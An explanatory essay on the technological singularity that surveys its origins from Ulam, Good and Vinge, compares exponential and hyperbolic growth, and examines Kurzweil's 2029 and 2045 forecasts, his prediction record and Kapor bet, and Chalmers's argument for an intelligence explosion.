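# The Technological Singularity: Whether and When It Might Happen, and the Case for Discussing AI Openly

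## What people mean by the technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people drive change faster than people can follow or predict. In the popular version, people build a machine cleverer than themselves, that machine builds a cleverer one, and before long humans no longer control the pace of events. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. Philosophers, AI researchers and company executives have since taken it up, and many of them have changed it. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, some of which conflict. Most writers use the term for the start of runaway progress, but a few use it for the inflexion point, when progress has been at its fastest and begins to slow down.

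Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though forecasters each use a different exact test for it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. As a rough threshold, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, requires a system to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He admits this assumes that something measurable deserves the name "intelligence" and can be compared across people, mice and machines, which not everyone accepts.

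### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of the word in this sense is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which he wrote seemed to be leading up to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He gives no date or mechanism and does not mention intelligent machines. (In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function has no limit, not even an infinite one. Both men knew this, but it is unclear whether Ulam meant the adjective technically.) Later writers have given this sentence a lot of weight. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) says von Neumann forecast the singularity's arrival, but Ulam's recollection does not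 support this, since it does not even make clear which of the two men used the word.

In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, in a passage reproduced in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician Irving John Good, in an IBM lecture titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. The most quoted version of his argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good inferred that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

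Good added that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Sandberg and Chalmers both end the quotation just before that important condition. Good also thought that someone would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry now looks more accurate.

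The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge linked the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, first in a 1983 opinion article and then in an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), describes a point at which our models no longer work and "a new reality rules". Vinge argues by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He thought that minds able to run such experiments at far higher speeds would be to us roughly what we are to animals.

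Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that "wake up" and exceed human intelligence
- large computer networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that a person with a computer counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

Every route except the biological one depends heavily on better computer hardware, and the steady improvement of hardware was Vinge's main reason for putting a date on the event. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within the next thirty, so Vinge named calendar years. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

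Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb, which he would not call a singularity. By this standard, Ulam's sentence does not describe a singularity either. Vinge says that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress.

### Three ideas under one name

By 2007, "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the prospects and dangers of superintelligence, sorted the people using it into three schools. His essay, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) published on its blog, describes a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim for each school.

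According to the school of accelerating change, people underestimate future change because they intuitively expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes, while advances in technology speed up further advances. The strong form of the claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive. The best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who puts the singularity at 2045.

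The event-horizon school is named after the boundary around a black hole, from behind which no light escapes. Its core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will produce a future different in kind from anything in the past hundred thousand years, when human brains did all the inventing. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. I think most chess players would agree that the example also counts against the strong claim, since a weak player who cannot guess a single move can still guess who will win.

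The intelligence-explosion school starts from the observation that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. One such loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, would be AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. Most people who now speak of an intelligence explosion mean a somewhat weaker version, in which AI speeds up AI progress until years of advances fit into months or less.

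Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, someone might extend today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. That prediction conflicts with the strong event horizon claim that nobody can predict what such minds will do, and with the strong explosion claim that the old trend would break because progress would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

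One can accept any one of these ideas without accepting the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose view Eden summarises, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that superintelligence would be a break in history. On a cosmic scale, he sees no reason to consider it more significant than the earlier emergence of other complex systems.

A simple model in Sandberg shows that a prediction horizon can arise without accelerating progress or machines that improve themselves. In the model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. To illustrate with invented numbers, people might score between 90 and 110, while machines start at zero and gain two points a year. The machines score below every person for 45 years, then pass through the entire human range in ten years and keep rising. After that, people can no longer reliably predict what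 the machines will do.

An intelligence explosion does not require an event horizon beyond which prediction is impossible. Chalmers, who takes the explosion as the core sense of "singularity", suggests that it might push speed and intelligence towards the limits of physics. The strong event-horizon claim rules out such predictions about what comes after the explosion. An explosion does not require a general, smooth acceleration of technology either, since one breakthrough in AI could start a loop of self-improvement even when other technology is advancing slowly.

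The AI researcher Toby Walsh rejects the idea of runaway self-improvement, but in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) he still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He thought people might have to program much of it painfully themselves. When someone does not believe in the singularity, it is therefore worth asking which idea they reject, since they may still expect machines that outthink everyone.

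### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

People often use "exponential" to mean "very fast", which hides a distinction that matters here. Let x be whatever is growing, x0 its starting level, t the time in years and k a constant. The speed at which x grows is dx/dt.

Exponential growth follows dx/dt = kx. The quantity grows by the same percentage each year, so its doubling time is constant at ln 2 / k, or about 35 years if k = 0.02. It eventually exceeds any given value, but it is finite at every date.

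In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the level reached. The simplest case is dx/dt = kx², where dividing both sides by x gives a percentage growth rate of kx. The solution is x = x0 / (1 − k·x0·t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(k·x0), when the denominator reaches zero. With x0 = 1 and k = 0.02, that happens after 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the next 6.25. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into the 50 years.

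| Years elapsed | Exponential (dx/dt = 0.02x) | Hyperbolic (dx/dt = 0.02x²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.00 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite |

After ten years the two curves differ by about two per cent, which is less than the error in most historical data. Early measurements are therefore little help in telling which curve the data follow.

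Sandberg discusses the more general form dX/dt = gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ (phi) expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth is exponential at φ = 1 and reaches infinity in finite time at any value above 1, so squaring X is not essential. The date is very sensitive to φ. With a starting level of 1 and g = 0.02, X reaches infinity after 50 years if φ = 2 and after 500 years if φ = 1.1.

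The same shrinking intervals appear in what Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose AI systems design the computers they run on, and double computing speed after every two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Chalmers distinguishes this from the intelligence explosion because machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. Vinge likewise doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight.

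In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbolic curve to human population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They used twenty-four estimates covering the years 0 to 1958, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, and the best fit made growth roughly proportional to the square of population. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not take the infinity literally. The curve held up for a surprisingly long time, and Willms notes that the population was still ahead of it in 1994. But growth had begun to slow in the 1960s, and Alexander (2019), in *1960*, treats that slowdown as the singularity's cancellation. In October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, the population is a little over eight billion.

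Sandberg does not conclude that such models are useless. A formula can describe growth well for centuries and then stop applying. Where it gives an infinity, something it leaves out has to take over. Hardly anyone expects intelligence to become literally infinite. Walsh points out that many advocates claim only exponential growth, which contains no mathematical singularity. He adds that even this claim depends on the measuring scale, since exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Unlike transistors per chip, intelligence has no obvious unit to count, so a claim that it will grow exponentially means little without a stated scale.

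### The questions that divide people

The most basic disagreement is whether the singularity will happen at all, and Vinge described how it might not. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers supposed, which could have left the hardware of 1992 ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he wrote, engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design and performance would level off, leaving computers that were superb at signal processing but never woke up.

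People who expect a singularity disagree about when it will happen. Good's prediction of the twentieth century and Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of 2021, which he later disowned, were both wrong. Chalmers was more cautious. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

How quickly AI would advance past human level is a separate question from when it would reach that level. Chalmers allows decades for each step from human-level AI to superintelligence, though he notes that some people would say days. The speed depends largely on what the AI has to improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes one type that needs only better software, a second that also needs better chip technology, and a third that needs better chip production as well. The third would be the slowest,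 because building new factories takes far longer than running new training runs.

Writers also disagree about whether a singularity would be desirable. Eden thinks that much of this disagreement comes from confusing two futures, one in which people enhance their own minds and one in which separate machines surpass them; writers tend to describe the enhancement in utopian terms and the machines as a threat. Good saw both hope and danger in machines. His 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and in his 1959 lecture he had written that handing all problems over to machines might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

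## Kurzweil's argument for 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ...", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay critical of him, quotes both claims. According to reading notes by the blogger Wink, Kurzweil published both dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept them in its 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

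Kurzweil's argument moves from the history of technology to the price of computing, then to the amount of computing a brain does, and finally to intelligence. The evidence is strongest for the price of computing and weaker for the later steps.

### The law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that evolving systems, including technologies, progress exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) traces the pattern back to the first cells. The first steps of life took billions of years, while the Cambrian explosion, when most animal body plans appeared, took tens of millions. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000, a "paradigm shift", his term for a fundamental change in method, took a century or two, and by 2001 it took only a few years.

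Kurzweil describes two feedback loops. First, engineers use each generation of computers to design a better one. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, which increases its growth rate.

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, starting slowly, rising rapidly and then flattening near some natural limit. But he argues that as one method flattens, researchers are pushed to find another, and the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. In computing he counts five methods so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

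Kurzweil's most quoted figures concern progress as a whole. He says its rate doubles every decade, so that a century of progress at the 2001 rate would take 25 years, and the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years' worth. These figures are correct only if each decade is counted entirely at the rate reached at its end. The first decade then counts as 20 years, the second as 40, and half of the third as another 40. With smooth doubling, the first hundred years' worth takes about 30 years, and the whole century produces about 14,800. The discrepancy hardly matters, because nobody has a unit for measuring progress as a whole.

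Kurzweil has also narrowed his claim. In 2001 he applied the law to all of technology. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he limits it to information technologies, after some people had asked why razors had gone from one blade to two to four but not to eight. He argues that storing or sending a bit of information requires hardly any physical resources, so information technologies can escape the limits of any one method.

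### The price of a brain

Kurzweil's data on computing cover 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. He plotted their speed per $1,000 on a logarithmic scale and got a line that curved upwards, whereas exponential growth would have produced a straight one. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

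To explain the curve, he offers a small model. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a speed proportional to V. That gives dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets total spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too, so that knowledge accumulates in proportion to N times V. The equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W, where g is the growth rate of spending. Now the percentage growth rate rises exponentially, and the result is a "double exponential". (The solution Kurzweil prints has the form (b^t)^t, which equals b^(t²), so its growth rate rises only in a straight line. Solving his equations correctly gives the double exponential he wanted.)

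A double exponential eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential, but unlike a hyperbolic curve, it is finite at every date. Kurzweil (2006) makes clear in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that "singularity" refers to an event horizon, not a point of infinity.

The formula he fitted to the data is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For the year 2000 the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second.

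He then estimates that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. For ten billion people, the total is 2 × 10^26 calculations per second. The table compares the dates in his essay with those the formula gives.

| Milestone | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Date in the essay | Date from the formula |
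|---|---|---|---|
| One brain for $1,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 2023 | 2023.8 |
| One brain for one cent | 2 × 10^21 | 2037 | 2037.5 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2 × 10^26 | 2049 | 2049.3 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2 × 10^31 | 2059 | 2059.6 |

Kurzweil does not worry much about errors in his estimate of the brain's computation, and if his curve holds, he is right not to. If a brain needs a thousand times more computation than he thinks, the first date moves from late 2023 to 2032. Even the shortfall of ten orders of magnitude that Vinge considered would delay it by only about 25 years.

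A bigger problem is that computing power per dollar has fallen behind Kurzweil's curve. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) checks his forecast that a computer costing about $6,000 in today's money would perform 20,000 trillion calculations per second in 2019. An iMac Pro costing over $10,000 performed 11 trillion, about 1,800 times fewer. Kurzweil's formula predicted that much computing per dollar for about 2010, so the machine was about nine years behind schedule. A graphics card would have been a fairer choice because it does more neural network calculations per dollar, but consumer cards also fell well short of the forecast.

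### How he gets to 2045

The 2001 essay contains no 2045. The date comes from the 2005 book, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the derivation. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies forecasts about AI.) In round numbers, it goes like this:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world spends about $10^12 a year on computing by 2030, which is a billion lots of $1,000. Each year's new hardware therefore performs at least 10^26 calculations per second.
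3. All living human brains together also perform about 10^26, so people are adding one humanity's worth of computing each year.
4. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26. A billion lots of that make 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil calls the fourth step the singularity and says the third does not expand human intelligence profoundly enough to qualify. AI Impacts finds this puzzling. If manufacturers were adding the equivalent of all human thought every year, that would already seem to be a profound disruption, and it is unclear why the disruption should wait for a factor of a billion. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* also notes that the book defines the singularity loosely, as a "future period" of very rapid and deep change rather than the arrival of a particular machine. The 2045 date therefore depends on the threshold Kurzweil chose. If he had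 chosen a thousand times human capacity, his own figures would put the event more than eight years earlier.

The last step also needs very fast growth. Getting from 10^17 in about 2032 to 10^26 in 2045 takes 30 doublings in 13 years, or one every five months. Even the double exponential of 2001 is slower than that, with a doubling time of about eight months in 2045.

Kurzweil has since described the curve differently. In 2010 he was still calling the growth of computing per dollar "doubly exponential". In a later interview with the radio programme Science Friday, he said that the same amount of money bought 75 quadrillion times more computing than 81 years before, and that the data formed "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means ordinary exponential growth. A 75-quadrillionfold gain is 56 doublings, or one about every 17 months. At that pace, the 30 doublings between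 the third and fourth steps take 43 years, which moves the singularity from the mid-2040s to the mid-2070s, though better algorithms might make up the difference.

It fits 2029 better. Kurzweil told the programme that matching human ability would take "about a trillion calculations per second" and that the latest hardware managed 135 billion. Getting from 135 billion to a trillion takes just under three doublings, or about four years. His 2001 estimate of what a brain does was 20,000 times higher than a trillion. However, his chart tracks what a fixed sum of money buys, so he may mean a trillion for each dollar spent.

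### From hardware to intelligence

The argument so far concerns how many calculations a machine can perform. Nobody has shown that a machine would think like a brain if it performed as many calculations, and Kurzweil does not claim that it would. In 2001 he called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and said where he expected the software to come from.

Kurzweil favoured copying the design of the human brain. Scientists would scan it in enough detail to see every neuron and connection, then work out how each region operates. Scanners outside the skull were improving, but he thought the most practical method would be to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. He expected that technology by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with using it to deliver human-level AI by 2029.

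The 2005 book adds a growth argument, which AI Impacts also sets out. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain-scan databases were both doubling every year, and researchers were quick to turn new data into working models. Kurzweil concluded that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially and would be sufficient by the time the hardware was ready. But he never says how much understanding is needed, so we can't use its growth to predict a date.

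In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this step in an article for *Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three ways they saw to get the software: understand the brain scientifically in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought the necessary understanding was unlikely by 2045 because it would take a massive acceleration of science.

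They expected the opposite of accelerating returns, a "complexity brake". In a passage that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they observe that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Evolution has shaped every structure in a brain to do a particular thing, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors. If they are right, each discovery about the brain makes the next one harder.

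In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book, which Kurzweil had written to answer critics who said that software was "stuck in the mud" or the brain too complicated. His main reply on complexity was that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression, with roughly half of that relating to the brain. That is far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so he concluded that the brain must use a modest set of rules over and over, with experience supplying the rest.

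This argument is a good answer to the claim that every structure in the brain needs its own explanation, but a weaker answer to the claim that understanding will come slowly. Short instructions can be very hard to work out from what they produce, and a genome builds a brain only inside a cell and a growing body, which also contribute a great deal.

Events since 2011 do not fit either side's account very well. Neuroscientists still have no detailed explanation of how a brain thinks, much as Allen and Greaves expected. Yet without one, companies have built AI systems that write essays and computer programs. They did this by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, which is closest to the third route, building something from scratch. Kurzweil had mentioned a similar idea in 2001, that computers would learn to read during the 2010s and could then go through all of the world's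 literature, but he considered copying the brain the most compelling route. The 2024 book reverses the order, with superhuman AI helping people to engineer connections to the brain. If machines do match people by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve much more credit for the date than for his original reasoning.

### Logistic curves and hand-picked milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis, who specialises in fitting S-curves to historical data, objects to the whole law. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) he argues that natural growth is logistic, so what looks like an exponential is the early part of an S-curve that will level off. Logistic growth follows dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L), where L is the ceiling. When x is one per cent of L, the growth rate is only one per cent below that of a true exponential, too little to notice in most data. Absolute growth is fastest at half the ceiling and then slows. Modis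 fitted such a curve to milestones in the history of the universe and concluded that the pace of change was already around its peak.

Kurzweil agrees that each method of computing has a ceiling, but says that the next method raises it, so that progress follows a chain of S-curves. His evidence is that this had happened four times by 2001, through two world wars and a depression. His forecast therefore depends on the next method arriving on schedule, which no curve fitted to the earlier ones can guarantee. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next and gave carbon nanotubes as an example. Chipmakers now stack memory chips, which he counted in 2010 as an early sign, but they still build them from silicon.

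Kurzweil also accepts that computing has a final limit, set by how much computation matter and energy can support. In 2001 he said that computing would not approach this limit this century, but that it would become an issue within a couple of centuries. By 2010 he calculated that computing would reach it late this century. Both estimates put the limit well after 2045, so Modis's objection threatens that date only if a particular method of computing stops improving and nothing replaces it.

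Another complaint concerns Kurzweil's charts of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The charts plot how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, and the points form a nearly straight line that descends towards the present. One reader questioning Kurzweil on Slashdot (2013) asked how he had picked the events, since entries such as "Human ancestors walk upright" and "art, early cities" seemed an odd mixture.

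Such a line can easily arise by accident. If events happened a billion, 100 million, ten million and one million years ago, the gaps between them are 900 million, 90 million and nine million years, so the points fall on a straight line whatever the events were. People who list milestones tend to produce roughly this spacing because they know far more about recent times and divide them more finely.

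In the 2005 book, Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists from different authors and reference works, which all showed much the same trend. This answers the suspicion that he chose the events to suit himself, but not the possibility that all fifteen authors paid more attention to the recent past. The data on computing per dollar do not have this weakness, since a calculation in 1950 counts the same as one in 2000. The 2029 and 2045 dates depend much more on those data than on events such as the Cambrian explosion.

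### How his dated predictions have fared

Kurzweil has offered his record of predictions as a reason to trust him, and he has written down enough of them for other people to check. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also points out that his businesses, including Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, depend on the credibility of his forecasts.

Kurzweil's most thoroughly examined predictions are those for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in the 1990s. In his 2010 review he counted 147 of them and scored 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" generally meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He combined the first two groups to get 86 per cent, a figure that Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* is often repeated by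 others. AI for Good, a United Nations programme, quotes Kurzweil as saying that 86 per cent "were correct to the year", but by his own count 78 per cent were.

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), an independent check organised by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, split the same predictions into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Each worked through them in a random order, so that nobody could choose the easy ones, and one volunteer rated all 172. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia rated the predictions more harshly, but its members did not follow a random order, so their result is less reliable.

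Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions from the same book. 34 volunteers made over 3,000 ratings of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the breakdown of the ratings.

| Scoring | Predictions | True or mostly true | Undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | none | 2% (another 12% "partially correct") |
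| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil complains that critics pick out his few mistakes and ignore the rest. That may be true of some critics, but Armstrong's volunteers assessed the whole list. Vague predictions do not explain the gap either. Even if every "cannot decide" counted in his favour, his score for 2009 would be only about 54 per cent.

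Most of the difference seems to come from how each side interprets the wording of the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing phones in shirt pockets, iPods worn as pins and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct, because he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. Someone who uses "computer" in its ordinary sense will disagree. Commenters on Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil calls a technology common once shops sell it, whereas most people would wait until they saw it in use around them. The commenters also thought the volunteers might be partly at fault, because they may not have known what was already on sale.

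The score also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. One passage predicts that intelligent roads will be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads will still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, although hardly anyone in 1999 would have doubted the second. Splitting predictions like this can raise the score, so Armstrong's method did not always work against Kurzweil.

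Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". This seems fair for the 2009 predictions, many of which were quite specific, although nobody has worked out how an informed guesser would have done on the same list. The 2019 results are worse, with 52 per cent of ratings a plain "false". Predictions about virtual reality lowered his score the most. He expected phone calls that routinely projected three-dimensional images into people's eyes, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. One commenter thought he had done much better on software. His 2019 list included machine translation in ordinary conversation and the wide use of neural networks, and few people in 1999 would have believed in either.

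How to adjust Kurzweil's later dates depends on the kind of mistake he makes. If he is generally ten years early, human-level AI moves from 2029 to 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he thinks, counting from 1999, it moves to 2059. But his software predictions are the most relevant to human-level AI, and a correction based on virtual-reality headsets may be too large for them.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

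In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet against Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the wager. Under *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

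The two men negotiated unusually demanding terms, which Kurzweil (2002) sets out in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview the computer and three human "foils" for two hours apiece, so a trial takes 24 hours of interviewing. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three people.

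Long before 2029, others began announcing that a machine had passed the Turing test. In 2014, the organisers of one contest said that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, had done so. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil tried the chatbot, found it lacking and posted the transcript. He did not claim the money, and he predicted a long period of dubious claims.

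*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, is a much more serious result. Two separate groups, university students and paid online participants, chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, which was more often than they picked the actual humans. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instruction, got 56 per cent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23 per cent, which shows that the participants were not just guessing.

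A machine has therefore passed the test by the ordinary standard of a short conversation, four years before Kurzweil's deadline, but it has not met the terms of the bet. The bet's interviews last two hours instead of five minutes, which gives a judge time to check whether the candidate remembers what it said, can learn a new game, or tells the same life story twice. The judges can also devote each interview to one candidate, while the participants in 2025 had to divide their five minutes between two. Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a prediction market that uses play money, have put his chance of winning at 60 per cent.

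Kurzweil made a film in which his AI character Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that Kapor would win their bet in that case, but that his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor thought a pass might take centuries if it came at all.

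## The argument from machines that improve themselves

Kurzweil bases his dates on trends in the price of computing. I. J. Good's older argument for an intelligence explosion does not rely on those trends or predict a date.

In Chalmers's account of the argument, a machine more intelligent than people is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any people can design. Since people designed that first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine. If each one does design a more intelligent successor, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

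This argument leaves out the size of each improvement. Suppose the second machine is ten per cent more intelligent than the first, the third is five per cent more intelligent than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its predecessor, yet none is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. An intelligence explosion requires gains that do not shrink this quickly.

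### Three premises and what could block them

Chalmers divides the route to superintelligence into three steps. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

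It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon" means within decades, and every line of the argument is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. The definition is deliberately narrow, because if it covered anything that prevents a singularity, the argument would show only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

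There are two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be an AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do so much faster.

Several philosophers deny that a computer could do what a brain does. Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary program can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be an ordinary computer, and that engineers could build something that uses the same processes. John Searle and Ned Block object that a simulated brain might behave like a person and still have no mind. For this argument, Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent output would transform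 the world whether or not it was conscious. The remaining objection is that something non-physical directs the brain and nobody can copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

The second premise requires that people create AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating brains is not clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers lists machine learning, which produced today's leading systems, as probably extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. An opponent could say that human intelligence happens to be at a level that is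 hard to improve on. Chalmers finds that implausible, because it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the limit.

The third premise is a more exact form of Good's inference. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. The argument assumes that any system more intelligent than its creator by a factor of at least δ can create a successor that exceeds it by at least the same factor. The rest follows by mathematical induction, since there is a first step and each step guarantees the next. If δ is 1.1, the series passes a hundred times the intelligence of AI₀ at the 49th generation.

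The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The most crucial premise, as Chalmers himself says, is the assumption about δ, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It states that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligence. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. Chalmers says that denying it may be an opponent's most promising option, and he was later mildly disappointed that none of the commentaries on his paper had concentrated on it.

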